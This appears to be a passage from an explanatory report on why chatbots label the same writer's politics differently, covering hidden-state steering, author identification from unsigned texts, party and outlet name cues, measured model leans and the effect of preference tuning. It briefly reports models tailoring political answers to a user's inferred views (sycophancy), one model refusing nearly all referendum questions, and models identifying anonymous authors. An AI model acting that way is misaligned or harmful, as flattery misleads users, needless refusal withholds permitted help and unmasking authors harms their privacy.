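### Changing the description of Bernie Sanders

A successful probe shows that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether Llama does, Tam altered its hidden states at layer 18 while it was writing. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, with Republican text towards one end and Democratic text towards the other. Tam either removed the part of each hidden state along this direction or pushed the state further one way, by 15% to 30% of its size.

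One prompt was "Bernie Sanders represents". With the partisan part removed, Llama continued with Vermont, the Senate and Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign. When pushed to the left, it wrote "the progressive wing of the Democratic Party" and "a champion of the working class". When pushed to the right, it wrote "the radical left" and added an invented byline for the conservative columnist Michael Barone.

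The person and the prompt stayed the same, so the change in the hidden states caused the change in the description. The model still placed Sanders on the left after both shifts, but the shifts changed how extreme he seemed and how warmly it described him. A shift along one direction in the hidden states can therefore affect both where the model places a person politically and how favourably it describes them.

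The method worked less consistently on other prompts. With the partisan part removed, Llama still wrote that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care", which is a conservative argument. When pushed to the right on repealing Obamacare, it listed medical associations that opposed repeal. Tam suggests that the model may represent partisanship along more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed.

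A model can also form an internal estimate of a person's politics from a name alone. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three small models to write a statement by each of 552 American lawmakers. The prompt named the person and described them as a politician, but didn't mention a party. The researchers trained probes on half the lawmakers to predict their DW-NOMINATE scores, which are based on voting records, then tested the probes on the other half.

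The best probe in each model read a single attention head, one of many small components in each layer. Its predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the lawmakers' scores. Averaging the 32 best probes raised the correlation to between 0.86 and 0.89. As with the senators, some of the correlation must come from telling the two parties apart.

Without further training, the probes for Llama 2 also ordered American news outlets by political slant from their names, much as Ad Fontes Media does, with a correlation of 0.80. Kim and colleagues also ran one probe on essays as a model wrote them, and it marked some passages as more liberal and others as more conservative.

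A model may therefore have something like a single left–right scale for lawmakers, outlets and arguments. If so, a byline and a phrase such as "property rights" could shift the same internal estimate in the same direction. This is conjecture, because Tam's probe was trained on texts and Kim's on names, they used different models, and all of those models are small and old by current standards.

### When a masked text isn't anonymous

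Researchers often remove the author's name so that a model has to judge the text alone. This may no longer work for well-known writers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave current models a single unsigned text and asked who wrote it, without web search or a list of candidates.

Their hardest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews and the reviewers' names had never been public, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.5% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5.4%.

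A model's success at identifying a writer depended mainly on how familiar it was with them. The researchers gave each model only a name and asked it to rate its familiarity. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 92% of the stories by writers it had rated as well known, but fewer than 2% of the texts by people it had rated as unknown. Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 31% of Reddit comments overall, and behind 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year.

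How much a model reasoned before answering also mattered, mostly for writers it had only a little information about. The table shows how often Fable 5.2 named the right Reddit user at its lowest and highest reasoning settings.

| Familiarity with the user | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 84.9% |
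| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.0% |

A chatbot can sometimes identify an author from the subject of a text alone. For 34 recent research papers, Opus 5.5 named one of the authors 12% of the time from a few keywords about the topic, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Longer texts were also easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified the writers of about 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

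The texts didn't include newspaper columns, but a famous columnist has the kind of large public record that made other writers easy to identify. A chatbot that receives a "masked" column may therefore recognise the author and base its answer on their reputation. Desai and colleagues asked for a name, though, and it is unknown whether recognition affects a political label when nobody asks who wrote the text. Tam's results do show that a model can hold information that it doesn't report.

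Two chatbots could disagree about a text because only one of them recognises it. If Fable 5.2 recognises the columnist's zoning essay and DeepSeek doesn't, Fable might answer "right-leaning" because of the columnist's reputation on guns, while DeepSeek might answer "centrist" because the essay is moderate. This explanation for disagreements about masked texts is a guess, but the gap in recognition between the models is large enough to make it worth checking.

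Rewriting a text only partly hides its author. When Gemini 4 Argon paraphrased Reddit comments to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying who wrote them fell from 16.8% to 10.4%. For a set of private peer reviews, it fell from about 41% to about 15%.

A text can reveal its author's political side even when the author is unknown. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) took 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties and replaced the names of leaders and parties with placeholders. A simple search for phrases, such as those speaking for or against the government, still ruled out at least one of the three leaders as a plausible author for 46% of the posts, which the researchers call a lower bound.

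### Adding a name to the same text

The opposite experiment keeps the text the same and changes the name cue, which is the name of an author, party or outlet attached to the text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) ran a test of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*. They gave each model 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos. Each statement appeared five times, once with no party named and once each attributed to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party and the far-right Freedom Party. In the statement "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", for example, the researchers added the party's name after "We".

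Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, labeled each statement as positive, negative or neutral about immigration. The Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the Social Democrats' name raised it by 6.7. The Freedom Party's name raised the chance of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. In the earlier study that this one replicated, human coders reacted only to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party.

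Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names sway language models more than people. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In the statistical model that matches the human study, the Green name raises positive labels by 45.6 points, compared with 22 points for human coders. The researchers' more cautious statistical model gives the 13.9 points above.

It's also debatable whether the effect is a mistake. "A modern and objective immigration policy" is so vague that a sensible reader would expect the Greens and the Freedom Party to mean different policies by it. A name is legitimate evidence about where an author stands, but relying on it becomes a problem when somebody wants to know what the text itself argues.

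The closest replication using left–right labels tested the effect of news outlets' names. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (Park and Kim, 2025) had models label articles as left, centre or right, first with no source and then under each of nine outlet names, from HuffPost to Breitbart. All six main models, including GPT-4.1, tended to shift their labels towards the named outlet's known leaning.

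The size of the shift in labels varied by model. On articles from AllSides, it averaged 0.27 for GPT-4.1 and 0.48 for Gemma 2, on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores direction. Labels generally shifted more in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family, and more in models with alignment tuning than in versions without it. They shifted most easily for articles with no strong slant. The columnist's zoning essay has no strong slant, so a name would probably affect its label more than that of an angry column about guns.

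Park and Kim found that even made-up outlet names could shift a model's labels. They invented names that sounded left-wing or right-wing, partly by combining pieces of real ones. On a scale where left is −1, centre is 0 and right is +1, the right-sounding combinations moved Qwen 2.5's labels to the right by 0.445 on average. Because the outlets didn't exist, the models were reacting to associations with the words. A blogger who calls a site something like "The Liberty Ledger" might get a more right-wing label for the same reason.

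Models sometimes seem to rely more on a text's source than on its words. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that models from the GPT-4o generation struggled to tell left-leaning from right-leaning news by its content, but could identify an outlet's leaning almost perfectly from its name.

A more recent experiment used the Spanish leaders' posts but measured support instead of placement. Yeste and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, play 791 invented people and judge each post with each leader's name attached and with no name. Support ran from −1 (rejection) to +1 (support). Adding the name of Pedro Sánchez, the centre-left prime minister, or Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the centre-right opposition leader, lowered support by 0.10. Adding the name of Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party VOX, lowered it by 0.19.

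Before the experiment, Yeste and colleagues also asked the model to place the three leaders on a scale from 1 (left) to 10 (right). It put Sánchez at 3, Feijóo at 8 and Abascal at 9. Its answers for each leader differed by at most one point across five wordings of the question. A famous name can produce a very stable placement, although this model's knowledge of the leaders ends in June 2024.

Neither of these newer experiments covers the leading chatbots of late 2026, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain. It probably also depends on the task. According to *Label Over Logic?* (2026), source labels bias people's judgments of fallacious arguments more than they bias language models' judgments. Models may rely more on the source when they interpret a vague statement, because the policy behind it often isn't in the text, whereas a fallacy is.

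A chatbot can infer an author's politics from a cue that doesn't identify a particular person. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement had no source. When the researchers attributed it to "a person from China", agreement fell to 0%. The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position. That inference from nationality to politics would be badly wrong about a Chinese dissident. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* points out that a written explanation may not describe what really produced the answer, but the drop in agreement is clear either way.

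### Writers who don't fit the pattern

Guesses based on groups work well on average but fail for unusual people, such as a columnist who attacks Donald Trump's tariffs because they interfere with free trade. That argument comes from the economic right, but most writers who attack Trump are on the left.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) offers some evidence about how models treat this kind of cue. The study used 9,830 articles from AllSides to estimate how much an article's tone towards a topic affected whether it was labelled left (0), centre (1) or right (2). The table shows how far the label moved to the right when the tone towards Trump changed from fairly negative (25th percentile) to fairly positive (75th percentile).

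| Who labelled the articles | Shift to the right |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained further on the experts' labels | 0.158 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.255 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 |

The models without further training reacted about twice as strongly as the human experts. Chatterjee found a similar pattern for other partisan topics, such as Hillary Clinton and healthcare, with effects two to three times as large. A model that gives tone this much weight would probably place the tariff column too far left.

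This comparison needs caution. Llama 3.3 also measured the tone of the articles, which could make its own labels follow the tone more closely. The collection builds on one by Baly and colleagues, in which most labels described the outlet. If many labels in the new collection do too, the human figures would be smaller simply because an outlet's label doesn't change with the tone of each article. The study also compared existing articles instead of rewriting them, and it didn't separately examine writers who break the pattern.

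The same cue can also shift different models' labels in opposite directions. For articles about the White House and about defence and security, a more positive tone moved Llama's labels to the left and the other labellers' to the right. Only Llama's shifts were statistically significant, so this may be weak evidence about the other labellers. But on such topics, two chatbots could infer opposite politics from the same feature of an author's column.

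The clearest evidence that models imagine different authors for the same text concerns age. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) collected three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" from writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old's answer was formal and cautious, describing happiness as a concept with "numerous interpretations". The 45-year-old joked about wanting season tickets for ice hockey.

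Six models had to match the answers to the writers' ages and genders. The table shows whom they chose as the author of the 17-year-old's answer and their average confidence across all three answers.

| Model | 17-year-old (correct) | 28-year-old | 45-year-old | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 33 | 3 | 0 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 2 | 3 | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 | 16 | 4 | 64% |
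| Grok 4.5 | 8 | 22 | 12 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 25 | 9 | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 4 | 25 | 13 | 88% |

Claude almost always chose the teenager, while DeepSeek nearly always chose an adult, and with more confidence. The models that were wrong seem to have treated formal writing as a sign of age, when the text was more likely formal because a student was writing for a teacher.

Claude's success may be less impressive than it looks. All three writers defied the stereotype, so a model that treated the question as a trick and reversed its first guesses would have got everything right. When the models had to estimate ages without the three options, Claude's success rate on the teenager's answer fell to 26%, and Grok, GPT-4o and DeepSeek never came within three years of the right age.

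Three short answers on one subject can't show how often such errors happen, and these errors were about age rather than politics. But the study does show that current models can infer very different authors from the same words. If one chatbot infers that a property developer wrote the zoning essay and another infers that a young renter did, they may well give the essay different political labels.

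We can only guess why the models differed. They may have learned from different writing by teenagers, reasoned for different lengths of time before answering, or learned during alignment tuning to avoid stereotypes to different degrees. Lee tried a small remedy, adding a sentence that asked the models to consider that writers may adapt their style to their audience. One model's accuracy rose by 21 percentage points and another's became nearly perfect, but the three weakest models didn't measurably improve. A similar reminder that a writer's views on zoning may not match their views on abortion might help some chatbots, but not others, place the columnist.

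## Whether a chatbot's own lean moves its placements

A common explanation for the columnist's two labels is that one chatbot leans further left than the other. This explanation assumes that raters judge other people's politics relative to their own, so a left-leaning chatbot should place the same author further right than a right-leaning one does. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) similarly warns that a model with a fixed left-liberal lean may label political texts differently from human annotators who hold other views.

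The earlier equation for a chatbot's rating included a shift, a_j, which moves every author by the same amount. The argument from lean is a claim about where that shift comes from:

a_j = −k L_j

L_j is the lean of chatbot j, with negative numbers on the left, and k is the share of the lean that carries over into its ratings. Lean has no effect on placements if k is 0, and the chatbot uses its own position as the zero point if k is 1. A chatbot with a lean of −4 and a k of 0.25 adds one point to every author's rating.

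According to this equation, two chatbots with the same lean and the same k add the same amount. They may both place the columnist too far right, but they won't disagree. When k is the same, only a difference in lean can make their labels differ, so the general finding that chatbots lean left doesn't explain much by itself. A shared lean is also hard to detect. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* warns that models trained on overlapping data can share a bias that no statistic calculated from their answers alone will reveal.

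### How much chatbots differ in lean

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, on subjects such as a $25 minimum wage and a halfway house in the neighbourhood. Each scenario had four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three judge models, two of them also among the eight tested, scored the answers from 0 to 20 on ten traits. Five traits, such as egalitarianism, count as liberal, and five, such as attachment to tradition, count as conservative. A weighted sum of the trait scores gives an overall score from −100 (furthest right) to +100 (furthest left).

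Seven of the eight models had average scores between about 25 and 39, which puts them left of centre. Grok 4.1 was the exception, but the paper gives three different scores for it: −22.7, −7.81 and −17.84. The second varied so much between scenarios that it was not statistically different from zero. Readers can check only the third, by applying the published weights to Grok's published trait scores. The other models' scores also differ between the paper's two tables. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the least left-leaning of the seven in one and the most left-leaning in the other, perhaps because the tables average different stages. It seems safe to conclude that Grok was to the right of the rest, but the size of the gap and the order of the other seven are uncertain.

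The scoring also mixes politics with tone by counting moral certainty as conservative and "nuanced pragmatism" as liberal. A cautious conservative therefore scores as more liberal, and a dogmatic socialist as more conservative, than their politics alone would suggest. Grok scored much higher than Claude on certainty and much lower on pragmatism. In the table that readers can check, these two traits account for about 14 of the 45 points between the two models.

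A *Washington Post* test from June 2026 found a smaller gap between Grok and its competitors. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the newspaper asked six models political questions and counted how often each gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 7% of the time. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave left-only answers more often than right-only ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-only answers half the time.

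The Decoder objects that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, since some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Many conservatives would also argue only against conquest, so doing so is poor evidence of a left-wing lean. The *Post* also limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for two sides. So the test partly measures how one-sided a short answer is, and a chatbot that always gives both sides could still favour one when asked to choose.

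*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) used more ordinary tasks. Before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026, the researchers had six models write Swedish essays, speeches, press releases and other texts about 107 political proposals. Another model rated how strongly each text supported the proposal, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −2 to +2. They then compared the models' average scores with the eight parliamentary parties' positions on 97 of the proposals.

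All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, though Grok was virtually tied between them and the centre-right Moderates. But no model's distances to the parties differed by a statistically significant amount after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political ...".

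The table shows which versions the three tests used. The last column gives two average distances, first to the Social Democrats and then to the Moderates.

| Family | PoliticsBench score (positive is left) | Left-only answers in the *Post* test | Distance to the two Swedish parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 24.8 (3.7 Sonnet) | 43% (Opus 4.8) | 1.48, 1.60 (Sonnet 4.6) |
| DeepSeek | 37.3 (V3.2) | 70% (V4 Pro) | 1.45, 1.60 (V4 Pro) |
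| Gemini | 28.4 (3.1 Flash-Lite) | 7% (3.1 Pro) | 1.49, 1.58 (2.5 Pro) |
| GPT | 29.1 (5.4-mini) | 80% (5.5) | 1.52, 1.56 (Chat Latest, May 2026) |
| Grok | −7.8 (4.1) | 40% (4.3) | 1.49, 1.49 (4.3) |

The Swedish distances are less informative than they look. The researchers coded every party position as −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that wrote only neutral texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party. All the distances in the study fall within that range, between 1.45 and 1.92. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, so its position in the middle may reflect caution more than moderate views.

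Some models also tended to support whatever the prompt proposed. On average, the five models other than Grok supported introducing a third legal gender but also repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. Grok opposed the first and strongly supported the second, which is a consistent conservative position. It also favoured making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, scoring 1.22, while the other five averaged −0.03. These differences on particular issues are better evidence than Grok's distance from any party that its lean is distinct.

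A model's lean also depends on the country whose politics it is measured against. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar study in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, and suggest that Swedish politics is generally further left. Support for public health insurance, for example, would put a model left of centre in the United States but would be unremarkable in Sweden. In Denmark, the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes the popular chatbots as centrist or left of centre.

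### A lean that changes with the task

The equation uses a single number for a chatbot's lean, but that number can change depending on how researchers ask about the same country's politics. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models came out centre-left. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote yes or no. Gemini refused almost every time, so Barmettler excluded it from the main analysis.

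The other eight models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums. Part of the change may come from replacing a four-point answer scale with yes or no. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision in 47 of the 48 votes, so it may have remembered the results instead of weighing the proposals.

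Some votes that look ideological did not reflect a political lean. Grok 4.20 voted yes only three times and Mistral Large only eight times, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. They would have looked right-wing on a test made up mainly of progressive proposals and left-wing on one made up mainly of conservative proposals.

An average can also hide strong views. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) placed 43 models on the same scales as American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. The models looked fairly moderate overall, but a single model could be left of strong Democrats on one issue and right of strong Republicans on another. The columnist has a similar mix of views. If such a chatbot measured others from its own position, it might place the columnist too far right on abortion and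 too far left on guns, and the two errors could cancel out.

A chatbot's lean can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left on three different tests when the prompt said nothing about the user. When the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican, the models' answers moved to the right, and the models that had leaned furthest left moved the most. A lean measured with anonymous questions may therefore differ from the one a particular user encounters.

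The first premise is still partly true. Grok differs from the other leading models on several issues, and most of the others lean somewhat left on American questionnaires. But the tests rank the rest differently. Gemini, for instance, is in the middle of the five families on PoliticsBench but gave by far the fewest left-only answers in the *Post* test.

### How people's own views affect their ratings

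People who rate politicians on a left–right scale tend to place those they dislike further from their own position (contrast) and those they like closer to it (assimilation). A socialist who dislikes a moderate conservative may place that politician on the hard right, while a conservative who admires the same politician may see little distance between the two of them. De Angelis's study of European voters, described earlier, fits the second premise more directly, since it found that right-wing voters saw parties as more progressive than the parties actually were.

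A rater who uses their own position as zero shifts everybody in the same direction, as the equation assumes. But contrast and assimilation depend on whom the rater likes, so the same rater can make errors in both directions. A left-wing reader who mainly knows the columnist for defending abortion rights might like the columnist and place them too far left. Another left-wing reader who mainly knows the columns about guns might dislike the columnist and place them too far right. So even a human rater's lean doesn't determine whether they will place a writer with mixed views too far left or too far right.

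Human raters can also be biased by things other than their own politics. In the human study that Vallejo Vera and Driggers replicated, coders used party names as a shortcut when they judged political statements. That shortcut could bias left-wing and right-wing coders in the same direction.

Language models may differ from people here. People learn what "moderate" means partly from friends and colleagues, who often share their politics, whereas a model learns the word from millions of texts by writers with many different views. The training texts that shape its use of a political label aren't necessarily those that shape its opinions, so it could give left-leaning answers about taxes and still use "centrist" much as an average journalist does.

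### Do models measure from their own position?

Two experiments suggest that a model's portrayal of the political middle can resemble its default answers. In *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024), GPT-4o's answers supported liberal values and moderately opposed conservative ones, both by default and when it was told to answer as a "Political Independent". *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with the Political Compass and found that telling them to be centrist barely changed their answers.

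Both results could occur because the models treat their own views as the centre, but there are other possible explanations. The vague instruction may have had little effect on GPT-4o, and the Gemma and Qwen models' answers were already near the middle of the Political Compass, so answering as a centrist would require little change. Neither experiment asked a model to place someone else on the political spectrum.

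Evidence from actual ratings is mixed. In the test by Kennedy and colleagues, Llama 3.1 rated news articles too far right, which fits the argument if it leans left. The other eight models mainly over-used the centre label, although most models lean left on American questionnaires. If a left lean regularly pushed placements to the right, more than one of the nine models should have clearly shown that error.

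The television scores fit the argument even less well. Dutta and colleagues chose their additional models partly because their political leanings differed, to check that the findings didn't depend on GPT-4o's politics. If the argument were right, Grok should have scored programmes further left than the other models did. Instead, it stretched the scores, making them more extreme at both ends. Llama 4 Scout scored programmes slightly further left than GPT-4o did. That would fit the argument if Llama 4 Scout leaned further right than GPT-4o, but Llama 3.1 made the opposite error with articles.

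PoliticsBench offers another test, because Khetan and Khetan chose their three judges for their different leans. In their initial experiments, GPT-4.1-mini was furthest left, Grok 4.1 was furthest right, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in between. On a scale from −100 to +100, the judges' average scores were 50.1 for a clearly left-wing answer, −62.3 for a clearly right-wing answer and 15.5 for a balanced one.

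The judges therefore placed the balanced answer somewhat to the left. If two of them lean left and measure from their own positions, the answer should have looked somewhat right-wing to those two. The scoring formula alone can produce this result, so it doesn't show that the judges have the opposite bias. Suppose a judge gives a balanced answer 10 out of 20 on eight of the ten traits, 2 for moral certainty and 18 for nuanced pragmatism. The certainty score adds 8 points and the pragmatism score adds 7, which places the answer 15 points to the left even though the judge saw no left-wing views in it. The result is therefore weak evidence against the argument that judges measure from their own positions.

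The agreement between the judges is stronger evidence. The standard deviation of their scores for the balanced answer was only 1.59, so the three judges' highest and lowest scores were at most about four points apart on a 200-point scale. If the judges' own leans strongly affected their scores, Grok would have scored the answer well to the left of GPT-4.1-mini. Agreement on the role-play answers was also high, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones.

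This result has two limits. First, the judges scored traits such as egalitarianism, and a formula turned those scores into a left–right position. Judges who agree about whether a text values equality could still disagree about whether its author is a centrist. Second, the researchers identified the judges' leans from their own early tests, not from an independent measure. In a different kind of rating, all four judges, including Grok, rated the encyclopedia Grok had written as less neutral than Wikipedia, with Grok giving the smallest margin.

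### Changing a model's lean

Comparing Grok with Claude can't isolate the effect of lean, because the two models also differ in their training texts, how they use the scale and much else. A better experiment would change one model's lean and then have each version place the same authors. A search found no such experiment, although researchers have done parts of it.

A chatbot's lean is easy to change with a prompt. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, telling GPT-4o that it was a Republican moved its average response to Republican statements from disagreement (−1.53) to mild agreement (0.90). Telling it that it was a Democrat raised its agreement with Democratic statements only from 2.43 to 2.84, because it already agreed with most of them.

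Training a model further on one subject can shift its lean on others. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions, one on left-leaning answers and one on balanced answers. The answers used dry academic language and named no parties or politicians. The right-leaning answers also moved the model to the right on most of the other subjects tested, such as criminal justice and the environment, and the left-leaning answers moved it to the left. Giving the original model a few of the same examples in a prompt moved it in the same direction, but much less. Even training on answers that preferred country music to pop or hip-hop moved the model to the right.

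In the closest experiment on judging other people's texts, *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models political personas and had them decide whether online content was harmful. Left-leaning personas labeled more content harmful and right-leaning personas less, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Personas with similar politics also agreed with each other more than with their opponents, especially in larger models. An assigned lean can therefore shift a model's threshold for applying a label.

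Political labels might work the same way, but where a columnist stands is closer to a factual question than whether a post is harmful. Harm is partly a moral question, and people on the left and right often answer it differently. A model playing a Democrat could still report that most people call the columnist a centrist. Tam's intervention on Llama did change how the model described Bernie Sanders, but it directly altered the model's internal processing of partisan language, so it didn't isolate the effect of the model's opinions.

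Researchers could run the missing experiment by asking each of the three copies of GPT-4.1 to place the same 50 columnists. If the left-leaning copy put them furthest right, the right-leaning copy put them furthest left and the balanced copy put them in between, lean would be the likely cause. Researchers could estimate k by dividing the difference in placements by the difference in lean, measured on the same scale. If all three copies gave the same placements, k would be close to zero, at least for this model.

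### Liking an author and locating an author

Some of the evidence that people cite for biased placements is about favourability. One example is the American Enterprise Institute's study of think tanks, mentioned at the start, which Pinto and colleagues published in August 2025. According to MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative campaign group, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek rated 26 prominent American think tanks on 12 criteria in the study. For objectivity, centre-left think tanks averaged 3.4 out of 5 and right-leaning ones averaged 1.8. The institute was itself one of the right-leaning think tanks that received poor marks.

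These scores measure favourability, so they don't show that the chatbots misplaced anyone. The American Spectator's *Artificial Intelligence Requires Human Understanding* reports that centre-left think tanks averaged 3.9 overall, while left-wing and centre-right ones tied at 3.4 and right-wing ones scored lowest. If the chatbots simply preferred the left, they would have rated left-wing think tanks above centre-right ones. A preference for organisations near the chatbots' own centre-left position would fit the scores better, but so would a preference for large, widely cited institutions.

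The result is open to dispute even as a measure of favourability. Shaviro (2025), in *Sometimes, it's right on front of your eyes*, objects that the study failed to apply Occam's razor, presumably meaning that right-leaning think tanks may have scored lower because their work was worse. Telling bias from accuracy would require an independent measure of quality, which the ratings don't provide.

Similar results exist for politicians. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that models assigned more positive sentiment to left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians and more negative sentiment to right-wing and far-right ones, and that larger models did this more strongly. The models must therefore be responding to something connected with a politician's side, but the sentiment scores don't show whether they would place that politician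 correctly.

A chatbot could still place organisations it rates poorly further from its own position than they really are, an effect called contrast. If it does this and rates the institute poorly, it will place the institute too far right. Researchers could test for contrast by having the same five chatbots place the 26 think tanks on a left–right scale and comparing the results with expert placements. If contrast occurs, the organisations with the lowest favourability scores should have the largest errors, in the direction away from the chatbot's own lean.

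But all five chatbots favoured left-of-centre think tanks. If each made roughly the same error, they would all give the institute the same wrong label and would not disagree about it.

### How much of the columnist's two labels lean can explain

To estimate roughly how large the effect could be, suppose three chatbots have leans of −4, −3 and +1 on a scale from −10 to +10. That is about the spread between Llama, GPT and Grok in PoliticsBench, if its scores can be divided by ten and their direction reversed. The columnist scored 1.4 under the Media Bias/Fact Check formula, where anything above 1.9 is right of the "Least Biased" range.

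If a quarter of each lean carries over into the chatbot's score, the three chatbots score the columnist at 2.4, 2.15 and 1.15. The first two label the columnist "right-leaning" and the third "centrist". If only a tenth carries over, the scores are 1.8, 1.7 and 1.3, and all three label the columnist "centrist".

If k is 0.25, the two left-leaning chatbots disagree only about authors within a band 0.25 points wide on each side of the scale. For the first and third chatbots, each band is 1.25 points wide. Lean is therefore a plausible cause when Grok and another chatbot disagree about an author near a cut point, but a poor explanation for most disagreements between, say, Claude and GPT. The agreement between the PoliticsBench judges suggests that k could also be close to zero.

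A difference in lean can explain the columnist's labels only if the chatbot that answers "right-leaning" leans further left than the one that answers "centrist". If Grok leans further right than Claude but calls the columnist right-leaning while Claude answers "centrist", their leans would have pushed the labels the other way. The chatbot that leans further left should also place left-wing authors closer to the centre, because a shift moves every author in the same direction. A chatbot that places left-wing authors further left and right-wing authors further right is stretching the scale, which a simple shift caused by its own politics can't explain.

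## How tuning, product instructions and memory change the label

A chatbot's maker can change the columnist's label without changing what the model has learned about the columnist. Alignment tuning affects which of several possible answers the model tends to give. The company's standing instructions and the user's chat history can then change the answer again.

### How each stage of tuning could affect a placement

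The open model OLMo 3 is a useful example because its developers publish their tuning data. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its 7-billion-parameter version learned to act as an assistant from about 2.2 million example answers, some of them generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. If the example answers about public figures are balanced, the model will tend to write a balanced paragraph about the columnist too. Training on answers from another company's models can also pass on those models' habits.

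The developers then trained OLMo on about 260,000 pairs of answers, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. GPT-4.1 judged other pairs. If the large model called writers "centrist" more often than the small one did, OLMo could learn to prefer that label without anyone intending it.

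A final stage rewards correct solutions, mostly in maths and programming, and probably affects political labels less.

As Tam (2026) notes in *The Neutral Mask*, DPO has the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both favour answers that raters prefer while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. In theory, the ideal result is:

P_after(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) × e^(r/β)

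Here r is how highly the raters value an answer, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. The symbol ∝ means the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 100%.

Suppose that before tuning, the model gives "right-leaning" a probability of 55%, "centrist" 35% and "hard to classify" 10%. The raters prefer cautious answers, so the factor e^(r/β) is 1 for "right-leaning", 2 for "centrist" and 4 for "hard to classify". Multiplying by these factors and rescaling gives probabilities of 33%, 42% and 24%. "Centrist" is now the most likely label, although tuning added no information about the columnist.

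Companies can also write down principles and have a model judge answers against them. A principle against labelling living people would make the model more likely to call both left-wing and right-wing writers "hard to classify". A principle that treats certain political views as harmful could change the model's lean, and might also lead it to rate writers who hold those views as more extreme.

### Models before and after tuning

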